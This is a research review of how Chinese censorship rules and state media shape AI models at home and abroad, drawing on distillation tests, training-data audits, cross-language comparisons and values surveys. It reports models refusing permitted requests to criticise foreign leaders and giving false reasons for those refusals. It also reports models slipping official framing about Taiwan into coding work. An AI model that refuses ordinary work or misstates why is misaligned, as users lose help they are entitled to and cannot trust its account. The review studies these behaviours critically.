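Censorship has not held Chinese models back abroad, although many observers expected it to when Baidu launched Ernie Bot in 2023, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026). The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi quietly became popular alternatives to Western models during 2025. Alibaba's models had reached 440 million downloads by the end of July that year, and CBS News puts Qwen's total at over 3 billion in October 2026, with Airbnb and Uber among its users. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one company's computers may download the same file thousands of times.

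Users often don't know which model a product is built on. The coding company Cursor drew criticism in March 2026 for basing its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. Political restrictions may matter less in coding products. Ozerov found that Chinese models typically refused less and leaned less towards official positions when they ran inside software for coding agents. But some models inserted terms implying that Taiwan is part of China into routine work, where a user might not notice.

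The best evidence on what survives when Chinese models are retrained comes from Japan. *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) identified 19 open models that six Japanese companies had built on Qwen or DeepSeek by July 2025. Developers in Japan favoured Qwen because it handles Japanese well and its licence allows commercial use.

The researchers tested four of these models, all based on Qwen, along with 17 Chinese models and four of Meta's Llama models. They used 300 questions in Chinese from a practice set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University published to help developers meet the government's requirements. The questions concern overthrowing the socialist system, harming China's security or image, and dividing the nation. One question is how to criticise the system without directly disparaging the party's leaders. A program searched each reply for phrases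 used to refuse ("I cannot answer") or hedge ("As an AI language model").

| Models | Refused or hedged | Replies out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 40.7% | 122 |
| Japanese, built on Qwen | 11.7% | 35 |
| Llama | 5.8% | 17 |

The gap between the Japanese models and Llama was about a sixth of the gap between the Chinese models and Llama: (11.7 − 5.8) ÷ (40.7 − 5.8) = 0.17. The share the Japanese models kept from Qwen could be higher or lower, because the Chinese average includes eight models from other families. Comparing each Japanese model with the version of Qwen it started from would give a better estimate. The method also misses replies that repeat the official position without a stock phrase, and Ozerov's survey suggests that such replies are now the more common form among Chinese models. Ito and Takaguchi conclude that some of the Japanese models kept clear traces of Chinese restrictions,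 which is consistent with an 11.7% average across quite different models.

### Can a model inherit silences from another model's answers?

The Japanese companies started from Qwen's weights. A developer can instead distil a Chinese model into a different one. In August 2026 the Swedish site Realtid reported that a model trained this way can inherit Chinese censorship without anyone programming it in (Staunstrup (2026), in *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI*), but the study behind the article found the opposite.

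CTGT, a San Francisco company, had used DeepSeek V4 Flash to train versions of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, on financial problems. It wanted to know whether those versions had also acquired DeepSeek's political restrictions. The concern was reasonable because earlier experiments on "subliminal learning" found that a model can acquire another's traits from unrelated text. In one experiment, a model with a preference for owls generated lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists developed the same preference.

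CTGT's founder, posting as cgorlla, describes the controls in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*. The company wrote 152 pairs of questions, each with one question about China and one about a similar subject elsewhere. For example, it paired the famine of the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four AI judges from different companies scored each answer from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated closely with 96 human scores (0.948). CTGT ran the models on its own machines because the hosting service OpenRouter had blocked some of the questions.

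On the core political pairs, DeepSeek's scores for Chinese and non-Chinese subjects differed by 45 points. Each newly trained model stayed within 1 point of the American model it started from. This design is stronger than the Japanese comparison because the pairs rule out general caution as an explanation and the starting model provides the right baseline.

The test was narrow, though. The training material was all about finance and contained nothing sensitive about China, and several readers objected that nobody should expect censorship to pass through it. cgorlla replied that even an expected result needs data to support it. Another reader pointed out that political answers in the training material could have taught the restrictions directly, so leaving those answers out tests whether restrictions can pass through unrelated text. The student and teacher models also came from different families,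 and subliminal learning has so far appeared mainly between models with the same starting weights. CTGT plans to repeat the test with Qwen as the student.

The result therefore doesn't contradict *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, which reports that R1's censorship carried over to models distilled from it. DeepSeek trained those models on R1's answers to a much wider range of questions, and built several of them on Qwen. An American bank that distils a Chinese model's financial reasoning probably runs little risk of copying its censorship, but a company that uses one to generate answers about history or current affairs may well copy its omissions.

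CTGT sells customised models to banks and other regulated firms, so it has an interest in calming fears about distillation. But it told Semafor that these models do not use Chinese ones. It has published its questions and code, so others can check the result.

### Whether a content law stops at the border

China's 2023 rules don't require Alibaba to limit what users outside China can ask, but the company does so, probably because running one model and one filter is cheaper than running two of each, and because under China's national standard a model's answers are tested before any filter is applied.

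China Media Project's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* (2025) suggests a more deliberate motive, which is that regulators might regard English speakers as a priority audience. In a preliminary test, Qwen followed official framing on a question about international communication only in English. This is weak evidence because it comes from one small test, and most larger studies have found stronger restrictions in Chinese.

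Outside China, the restrictions have no legal force. A Japanese company may remove the restrictions through further training and sell the resulting model to the public, whereas a Chinese company that did the same at home would risk breaking the rules. For foreign users, Chinese content law is therefore a default setting that remains until someone has a reason to change it, which a bank using a model to price options may never have.

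A study comparing countries that classed the Japanese models built on Qwen as "Japanese" would attribute some effects of Chinese rules to Japan. It would also underestimate how much the two countries' laws make their models differ.

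## State media and speech restrictions in models built elsewhere

Chinese rules can affect a foreign model even if its developer never uses a Chinese model, because American companies also train on text from the Chinese internet. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *State media control influences large language models* that ChatGPT and Claude describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, and that a similar gap appears for other countries with little press freedom. State control of the media is probably part of the reason, but the researchers could test this directly only on a small open-weight model.

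Some American models also refuse to help people criticise particular foreign leaders. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that ten models refused such requests more than twice as often when the leader's country had restrictive speech laws. Caution about risks to users explains those refusals better than state media does.

### A chain of six studies

Waight and colleagues use the term "state-coordinated media" for news that the Chinese state scripts or selects. One of their two collections held 530,694 articles that party and commercial newspapers printed from government scripts, and the other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They ran six studies to trace the influence of such text from training data to a chatbot's answers.

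| What the researchers did | Main result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Searched an open training corpus for state-coordinated text | 3.1 million matching documents, 1.64% of the Chinese part | Descriptive |
| Gave commercial models the first half of typical state phrases | Models completed 3% to 10% | Descriptive, and indirect |
| Trained Llama 2 13B further on state-scripted news | More pro-government answers in nearly 80% of comparisons | Experiment on training data |
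| Asked the same questions in Chinese and English | Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of pairs | Experiment on language only |
| Repeated this with real users' questions | Same direction in every model | Experiment on language only |
| Compared 37 countries | Less press freedom, more pro-government answers in the local language | Correlation |

The Llama study is the only one in which the researchers changed a model's training data. They also changed the language of a question, which showed that language affects the answer, but not that state media is the reason.

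The open corpus was CulturaX, a multilingual collection derived from Common Crawl. The researchers counted a web page as a match if it shared so many five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article that one had probably copied the other, or both had copied a third text. Among pages that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Pages about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate of 1.64%.

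Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked a list of state outlets would still collect most of this text. Similarly, the filtered data in the Swiss experiment still contained *New York Times* articles because other sites hosted copies.

Waight and colleagues stress that there are 41 times as many matches as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. That figure compares text copied anywhere on the web with pages hosted on one site. When they also searched for text copied from Wikipedia, the ratio fell to 12, which is still large.

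OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers looked for signs of it in the models' outputs. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were most typical of state-coordinated media and gave five models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. Lucky guessing is an unlikely explanation, because the state phrases were less predictable than the common ones. The percentages do not measure how much state media the models memorised in total, since the researchers chose phrases that models were especially likely to remember.

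### Adding state text to a model

Meta's Llama 2 13B suited the experiment because it had been trained on very little Chinese text. The researchers continued its pretraining in three runs. One used scripted news, another used unscripted news from state-controlled outlets on similar topics and dates, and the third used ordinary Chinese web pages with state-coordinated text removed. They trained every version on the same English instructions, asked each one 144 questions about China in Chinese, and had GPT-4o judge whether its answer was more favourable to the government than the original model's. If the extra training had no effect, GPT-4o would choose the new model's answer as more favourable half the time.

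After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model won nearly 80% of comparisons, up from 50%. Training on unscripted news and ordinary web pages also raised the figure, but by less. Part of the rise therefore comes from training on any Chinese text, and the effect of the scripting itself is smaller than the full increase.

The researchers asked each version of the model whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 unscripted news articles answered no and described a hybrid system. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles described China as a democratic country whose system reflects "people's democracy".

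This is good evidence that state text can change a model's opinions, but the experiment differed from commercial training in ways that probably enlarged the effect. The state text came last in training, and later text influences a model more than earlier text. All the added text in the scripted run was also state-coordinated, compared with 1.64% of the Chinese text in CulturaX. The result therefore can't be used to estimate how much state media has changed the opinions of ChatGPT or Claude.

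Researchers could come closer by training one model on the Chinese part of CulturaX and another on the same text without the 3.1 million matching documents. But this would measure only the effect of text the state had added, not the effect of losing criticism that censors had deleted or that people never dared to publish.

The scripted news also affected answers in other languages. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, whose scripts share many characters with simplified Chinese, and weaker in Korean. English answers changed too, so testing a model in English reduces but does not remove the influence of Chinese state media.

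### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models learned from Chinese state media, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. To test this, nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, one originally in Chinese and the other in English. The researchers had translated one answer in each pair into the other's language so that the assistants couldn't tell which was originally Chinese. The assistants chose the Chinese answer as more favourable 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on other questions.

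With AI judges and a larger set of questions, the figure was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for the larger GPT-4o, and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The same pattern appeared with questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

Chinese writers may write more favourably about their own country even without state control. The Llama experiment partly supports this, since ordinary Chinese web pages also made that model more favourable. But several of the commercial models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, and showed no such preference for Britain or the United States. Patriotism doesn't explain why a model would favour North Korea, but the positions of China's state media might.

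The comparison of 37 countries tests the patriotism explanation more directly. Waight and colleagues chose countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official language, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Denmark, so that one country's media would supply much of the text in that language. They asked models about each country's leaders and institutions in its own language and in English, then compared the results with the country's score on the Reporters Without Borders press freedom index.

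In countries with less press freedom, answers in the local language were more favourable to those in power than answers in English. In the freest countries, they were about as favourable as the English answers, or slightly less so. A general tendency for people to write warmly about their own country would not explain this difference, because Danish answers would then have favoured Denmark as Vietnamese answers favoured Vietnam.

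The pattern is still a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from Denmark in wealth, education and the amount of text they put online. The researchers found that the pattern did not appear in questions about the United States and China, so the models were not just more positive about everything in those languages. It also remained when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language, so unusually hostile English text can't be the whole reason.

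### The 2026 rerun

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and by the time it appeared, companies had essentially retired the models it tested. The researchers therefore repeated their tests on current models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, as they explain in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*.

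Messing, one of the researchers, reports that every current model still gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English about Chinese leaders and institutions. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. The 38 include China, which *Cross-National Audit*, the project's page on this test, treats as a reference point separate from the other 37.

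For the rerun, the researchers changed the method by leaving out questions that a model had refused to answer in either language. This removed 33.6% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's questions in the comparison of countries and 2.5% of GPT-5.5's, so the models' results are based on rather different sets of questions.

Messing also found that newer models complete far more of the state phrases than older ones. Larger models generally memorise more, so some increase is likely. But *Memorization Evidence* explains that only the newer models received an instruction to continue the text without comment, and that they could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. Both changes make a successful completion easier and may account for part of the increase.

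A small difference between a model's answers in two languages can mean that the model has little bias or that it has the same bias in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers about China were more favourable than its English ones in only 59% of cases. According to *Model Audit*, the gap is small because the model is already strongly pro-China in English, where it describes the political system as "whole-process people's democracy".

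When the researchers compared models within the same language, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. In the original paper, DeepSeek-R1's answers were more pro-China than GPT-4o's on 99% of the questions. American models may have absorbed some of the Chinese state's positions, but a model's origin still makes a large difference.

### State media in search results

State media can also reach users without being in the training data, because chatbots search the web and cite what they find. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) measured how often seven AI systems cited state media, using news outlets in 77 countries. State-controlled outlets received 16.7% of the citations when the question was in a country's own language and 6.0% when it was in English. In a separate set of English prompts, the systems cited state media no more than its share of web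 traffic would predict.

State media may reach models built elsewhere partly because it is free to read. *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026), by the Washington think tank FDD, points out that many prominent Western news sites charge readers and block AI crawlers, while state outlets do neither. Copyright opt-outs could therefore raise the share of state media in what a model learns from or cites.

Opt-outs should have only a small effect on state media's share of training data as a whole. If they removed 7% of all other text, the top of the range in the Swiss study, a state media share of 1.64% would rise only to about 1.76%. The effect could be much larger for news, because news publishers opt out more often than most sites.

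Researchers may soon be able to measure how much state media from many more governments is in the web data used to train models. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles in 114 languages, built partly for that purpose.

Removing the text is difficult. Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Esade Business School, who did not take part in the research, suggests in Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) that developers avoid treating thousands of copies of one state narrative as thousands of independent voices. Ordinary removal of duplicates is not enough. Waight and colleagues found 3.1 million matches in CulturaX even after its makers had removed duplicates, presumably because many pages copy only part of an article or change some of its wording.

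### Why this complicates comparisons between countries

Comparing Chinese and American models assumes that the American ones show what happens without Chinese rules. If Chinese media control has changed the American models too, the comparison understates that control's effect.

Suppose that 70% of a Chinese model's answers favour the government and 40% of an American model's do. The difference is 30 points. If the American figure would have been 30% without any state-influenced text, and the Chinese model would also have scored 30% without media control and content rules, the full effect of Chinese rules is 40 points. The comparison has missed a quarter of it. (These numbers are invented.)

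The problem is smaller for studies that count refusals. None of the American models in Pan and Xu's study refused more than 3% of the questions, so Chinese state text could have narrowed the gap in refusals by at most 3 points. It could have narrowed the gap in the content of answers much more, since the influence that Waight and colleagues describe appears mainly there.

Asking every model in English helps, but it also hides part of what Chinese-speaking users experience. Comparing against a country other than the United States doesn't solve the problem either, because developers in France, Japan and elsewhere use much the same web data.

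The rules responsible also differ from those in the earlier cases. China's 2023 Measures regulate AI services, whereas the state controls the media through censorship, ownership and party directives to newspapers, and most of these controls predate chatbots. Repealing the Measures would not remove the millions of scripted pages already on the web.

Waight and colleagues found no evidence that any government had deliberately tried to influence chatbots in this way. They expect governments to try, since a chatbot repeats a state's position without showing where it came from.

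### Protest flyers and satirical poems

The 14% and 34% refusal rates that Fortune reported come from a test the Oversight Board ran in March 2026. The Board reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust but had no role in the research.

The Board compared five places with enforced laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that lack such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place, it asked the models to write a critical protest flyer and a satirical poem about each of four targets: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or party, and the government in general. It repeated every request five times.

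All requests were in English and came from Australia, which was not one of the places in the test. The Board reached the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services and switched off those companies' extra safety filters, so the refusals came from the models themselves. A program sorted the replies and agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time. It counted evasions, such as a "satirical" poem with no criticism, as refusals.

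| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% | +43 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% | +30 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% | +29 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% | +28 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% | +26 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% | +1 point |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% | 0 |
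| Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, average | about 45% | about 66% | about +21 points |

The last row is calculated from the overall averages and the other eight models' rates. It suggests that these two models account for well over half of all refusals about permissive places.

The two DeepSeek models' gaps are about the same as those of Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, and much smaller than Claude Sonnet 4's. Their origin was more visible when the Board asked for opinions, as both always answered that people should not protest against the Chinese authorities.

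The difference between the two groups of places is unlikely to be due to chance. The five restrictive countries had the four highest refusal rates and the sixth highest, with Taiwan fifth. Only two of the 252 ways to choose five places from ten would rank the chosen five this high or higher, a probability of 0.8%. But the Board did not pick the countries at random. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, classes all five restrictive countries as "not free", so their speech laws exist alongside many other kinds of repression.

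The results varied by leader. The Board asked five times for a protest flyer about each one, and the figures below are the number of refusals.

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdogan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
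| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump, United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III, United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick also refused all five requests for flyers about Cambodia's king, Norodom Sihamoni. With only five attempts per leader, a difference of one or two refusals means little, but the gap between five and none is hard to attribute to chance.

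The models' explanations for refusing were often false. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write a flyer about Erdogan on the grounds that it could not target any political figure, "regardless of country", although it had written all five flyers about Trump.

### Legal caution, training data or safety training

The Board could not determine the cause, but its results fit some explanations better than others.

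Developers may want to avoid legal trouble in the countries concerned. All six companies in the test tell their users not to break local laws, and Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's ban on insulting the monarchy when it refused to criticise the king. But legal caution doesn't explain why Taiwan, which has strong protections for free speech, had the fifth-highest refusal rate, with the two Claude models refusing most. It also doesn't explain why Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer about Erdogan even though Turkey enforces its restrictions, or why Gemini 3 Flash refused nothing when Google faces the same laws with both of its models.

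State media in the training data is a weaker explanation for these results than for those of Waight and colleagues. When asked for an opinion, the models were less likely to say that people should support the restrictive governments, and Llama 4 Maverick often gave human rights as its reason. If the models had absorbed favourable views of these governments, they should have defended them. The requests were also in English, where Chinese state media should have less influence.

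A country's speech laws could also influence models built elsewhere through news coverage of those laws. English-language news reports frequently describe people who went to prison for insulting the Thai king. An American model that learned from these reports might associate criticism of the king with danger, even if every report condemned the law.

General safety training alone would make a model refuse requests at the same rate for every country, as GPT-5.2 nearly did. Refusal rates for opinion requests were equal, at 41% for both permissive and restrictive places. Rates for requests for material that satirised or justified violence were nearly equal, at 94% for permissive places and 92% for restrictive ones, although rates that high leave little room for a difference.

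Training that teaches a model to protect its users fits the flyer results better, because the danger to a protester depends on the country. Most models refused flyers more often than poems, and a flyer is more likely to bring people onto the street. When models advised against protesting in a restrictive country, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive countries. Such explanations don't reliably show what caused an answer, but the difference is large. Protecting users does not explain the Taiwan results either, because criticising the president is safe there. Models may have treated Taiwan as sensitive because of its dispute with China.

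The Board suggests that weaker differences may come from associations in the training data and more consistent ones from post-training. The contrast between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which come from the same company, supports a large role for post-training, though the two models may differ in other ways.

The Board emphasises that the user was in Australia, where the flyers were legal. But a model reached through an API normally receives only the text of a request, so it may not have had this information. Researchers could test the protective explanation with pairs of prompts that are identical except that the user lives in Brisbane in one and Bangkok in the other. If a model wrote the flyer only for the Brisbane user, its answer would depend on the user's risk. If it refused both, Thailand's speech law would in effect be limiting what an Australian could write with it, whatever the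 developer intended.

### How the developers responded

Meta declined to comment for a Fortune article that covered both studies, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond (Osmonbekov, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI also did not answer questions from the Associated Press about the research by Waight and colleagues.

Anthropic trains Claude to be politically even-handed and reports a score of 94% on its own evaluation of this. xAI says it aims to maximise users' control, which is consistent with Grok 4 Fast writing every flyer and poem in the test. Neither of these general statements explains why a model would treat Xi and Trump differently.

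The Board wants developers to publish the government requests they receive and to tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer. If a company disclosed that it had received no request about Thailand and had no policy on the Thai monarchy, outsiders could rule out direct legal pressure and look for the cause in the model's training.

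## Political judgements and stated values of models from different countries

Models built in different countries can express different views even when they answer every question. Chinese and American models differ clearly in how they describe Chinese dissidents and communist leaders, but they give similar answers to surveys about morality. The language and wording of a question often affect the answer more than the developer's country does. No study has isolated the effect of a law on a model's values.

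### How models describe political figures

In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models about 3,991 politicians, activists and other public figures. The models came from the United States, China, Russia, Europe, Israel and two Arab countries. The researchers questioned each model in late 2024, in whichever of the six official United Nations languages it supported.

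The researchers first prompted the model with only "Tell me about" and the person's name. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description, attributed it to an unnamed writer, and asked what that writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". They used this indirect method because asking for a moral judgement directly had often led to refusals, and because people more often ask a chatbot who someone is than whether it approves of them.

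GPT-4 then tagged each person with political positions, such as support for human rights or for nationalisation, and the researchers averaged the ratings for each of 61 tags. They treated every combination of model and language as a separate respondent and looked for the main dimensions on which the 77 respondents differed. One dimension, from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7% of the variation. A second, from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world, accounted for 11.3%.

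These percentages don't measure the effect of a model's country. Where respondents fell on the first line also depended on language. Answers in English, French and Spanish were towards the progressive end, while answers in Arabic, Chinese and Russian were towards the opposite end.

When the models were grouped by region, the Arab models differed most from the rest and were less favourable to people associated with equality and minority rights. Western models were especially favourable to such people, and Chinese models were especially critical of China's opponents. Buyl and colleagues compared American models answering in English with Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much higher, while the Chinese models rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders higher.

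That comparison changes both the language and the developer's country, so it cannot separate their effects. The regional averages have the same problem to a lesser degree, because the Russian models answered only in Russian and English and the Arab models only in Arabic and English, while several Western models answered in all six languages.

The study also gives no single figure for how far apart the regions are. Ratings were higher overall in Arabic and Chinese, and the German model Teuken chose "very negative" unusually often, so "positive" may not mean the same thing from one respondent to another. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, thinks the effects may be relatively small in isolation but substantial given how many people use these models.

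### Whose home audience the restrictions fit

Noels and colleagues used their distinction between open refusals and silent omissions to analyse 156,486 of these descriptions, written by 14 models about 2,371 political figures. Only 3.3% were refusals, but these followed a pattern.

| Model | Where refusals were most common | Fit with the home audience |
|---|---|---|
| GigaChat and YandexGPT (Russia) | In Russian, and about people born in Russia | Language and subject |
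| DeepSeek and Qwen (China) | In Arabic, and about people born in China | Subject only |
| Wenxiaoyan (Baidu, China) | Few about people born in China, but many omissions overall | Unclear |
| Gemini with its default filters (US) | About people born in the US and other developed countries | Subject only |
| Claude and GPT-4o (US) | In Chinese | None |

Both Russian models often gave the same prewritten reply to different questions, which suggests a deliberate filter. The filter could serve a legal requirement or a company's wish to avoid trouble at home. American law doesn't forbid chatbots to describe American politicians, but Google evidently chose to make Gemini cautious about them. So a restriction that fits a model's home audience isn't enough to show that a law caused it.

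The evidence on omissions is weaker. The researchers counted an omission when a model left out praise or an accusation that at least 80% of the models had included. In their English descriptions, the models reached that level of agreement on accusations and praise concerning international crimes for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China. Most of the models were Western, so the method may also treat a Western consensus as the complete account. Wenxiaoyan, YandexGPT and Claude omitted the most, but they also wrote shorter answers.

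### Moral surveys find much smaller differences

Governments have obvious preferences about political figures. Other researchers have used surveys designed to measure people's values more broadly. In an early attempt, *LLM-GLOBE* (Karinshak, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared four Chinese and four American models on nine cultural dimensions.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of ten Chinese and ten American models with those of people in both countries on two surveys. About 500 people per country had answered the first, which had 36 statements about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. Over 2,000 per country had answered the second, which asked whether 19 actions, including divorce, euthanasia and corporal punishment, can be justified. The researchers gave each model each survey 20 times under each set of instructions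 and measured how closely its pattern of high and low ratings matched each person's.

On the moral concerns survey, all 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and the developer's country made no detectable difference. On the survey of actions, their similarity to Chinese people was on average 0.30 lower than their similarity to Americans, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones.

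Some answers contradicted national stereotypes. Chinese models rated homosexuality slightly more justifiable than American models did, although Chinese respondents found it less justifiable than Americans did.

The 0.03 may understate the difference between the models. Five of the 20 models always refused some questions about actions, and the researchers left them out of that comparison. The survey's questions about security and political systems were also unusable because there were no Chinese responses to compare with. Chinese content rules would be most likely to matter on those subjects.

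Other tests have also found little difference by country. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten leading models a standard values questionnaire and everyday scenarios, and found that American and Chinese models behaved almost identically, while the 47 people in the study varied widely. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, put a Swiss election questionnaire to 66 models from five countries. All of them landed in a narrow area left of the centre of parliament, and the developer's country did not predict their position (p = 0.872). However, the Swiss questionnaire is a weak test of the effect of Chinese content laws, because Chinese regulators have little reason to care whether a model supports a Swiss minimum wage.

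*MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector AI, found a regional gap in support for freedom, one of the values it takes from the constitution. European models had a median score of 0.83 and Chinese models 0.67. No model was consistently negative about any of the values. The results also depended heavily on the scoring method. Small models did worse than larger ones when a language model judged the answers, but better on most values when a specially trained classifier judged them.

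Models' stated values can also vary with whether the models are open or closed. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that most leading models resembled the same human value profile, but that closed models deviated from the human baseline by 87% on average and open ones by 43%. Because many leading Chinese models are open and most leading American ones are closed, researchers could mistake a difference between open and closed models for a national one.

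### Whether the answers are stable

Barmettler tested whether models' answers to a political questionnaire match how they would vote, giving nine models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums held between 2021 and 2026. One refused nearly everything. On the questionnaire, the other eight agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte, but on the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. Part of this shift may be because the questionnaire had four answer options and the referendums had only yes or no.

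A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its votes, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link. Grok voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. If a questionnaire contains many proposals for change, a model that rejects most of them could look left-wing or right-wing depending on which side proposed them. The votes are also an imperfect test, because GPT-5.4 matched the real outcome in 47 of 48 cases and may have learned many of the results in training.

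Language affected some models far more than others. GPT-5.4 gave consistent answers across German, French, Italian and Romansh 98% of the time, while Mistral did so 50% of the time. Models also tend to choose an option because of its place in a list, so careful researchers ask each question with the options in both orders. Ozerov's yes-or-no tests of Chinese models had already shown that limiting the possible answers can change the result.

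Having models write free text avoids forced choices, but the results are sensitive to the prompt's wording. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models from five countries write about 74,000 passages on 14 topics in 16 languages. For each topic and language, a model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones, each from a different prompt. The researchers measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. Differences among the ten neutral passages for the same model, topic and language made up 88% of all the variation. These differences came from the wording of the prompts, since the figure did not change when the researchers removed the randomness in how models choose words. A study that asks each question in only one wording may report a difference between countries that another wording would reverse.

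### Language, company policy and borrowed text

The remaining 12% of the variation in Amayuelas and colleagues' study was systematic. Language accounted for 62% of that part, topic for 26% and the choice of model for 12%. Differences between models therefore made up about 1.4% of the total variation (0.12 × 0.12), so the developer's country can explain at most 1.4%.

This upper limit is low, but it applies only to what the study measured. The study placed each model's neutral passages on a scale set by that model's own arguments for and against a position. If a Chinese model wrote a weak case against its government's view, its neutral passages could still fall halfway between the two sides and look balanced. The language effect might also partly reflect law, because state control of the media shapes the text available in a language.

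Haslett and colleagues found a similar ratio by a different method. On the survey of actions, asking in a person's own language raised a model's similarity to that person by 0.042, while having a developer from the same country raised it by 0.008. Both increases were much smaller than the 0.30 gap. The effect of language also varies by company. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) gave three American models personal dilemmas from ten countries. Switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, and left GPT-5.4's unchanged.

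Company decisions can also produce large differences under one law. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven open-weight models before and after post-training. Each model read about conflicts between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft, and had to choose which country had acted more justifiably. The study swapped the countries' roles and order to cancel out any preference for the first option. The table gives the Chinese models' preference for China when asked in English, as the logarithm of the odds. Zero is neutral, and +2.91 means odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

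| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 |

All four models were released after China's 2023 rules took effect, but only Qwen clearly favoured China. Yi ended up closer to each of the three Western models tested than to Qwen. The Western models had shifted against China during post-training, by between 0.72 and 2.04, though no law required it. A company's ordinary choices of training examples and raters can therefore produce a national tilt.

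The title claims more than the experiment can support. Before post-training, a model may hold a preference that a forced choice doesn't reveal, as Bladon and Bent acknowledge. The GLM "before" version may also have already had some post-training.

Buyl and colleagues found similar differences between models from the same country. Among the American models, Gemini was the most favourable to progressive figures, while Grok was more favourable to figures associated with national sovereignty. Among the Chinese models, Qwen was relatively favourable to figures linked to sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's model to those linked to central planning. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Alibaba was developing Qwen for an international market and Baidu was developing its model for a domestic one.

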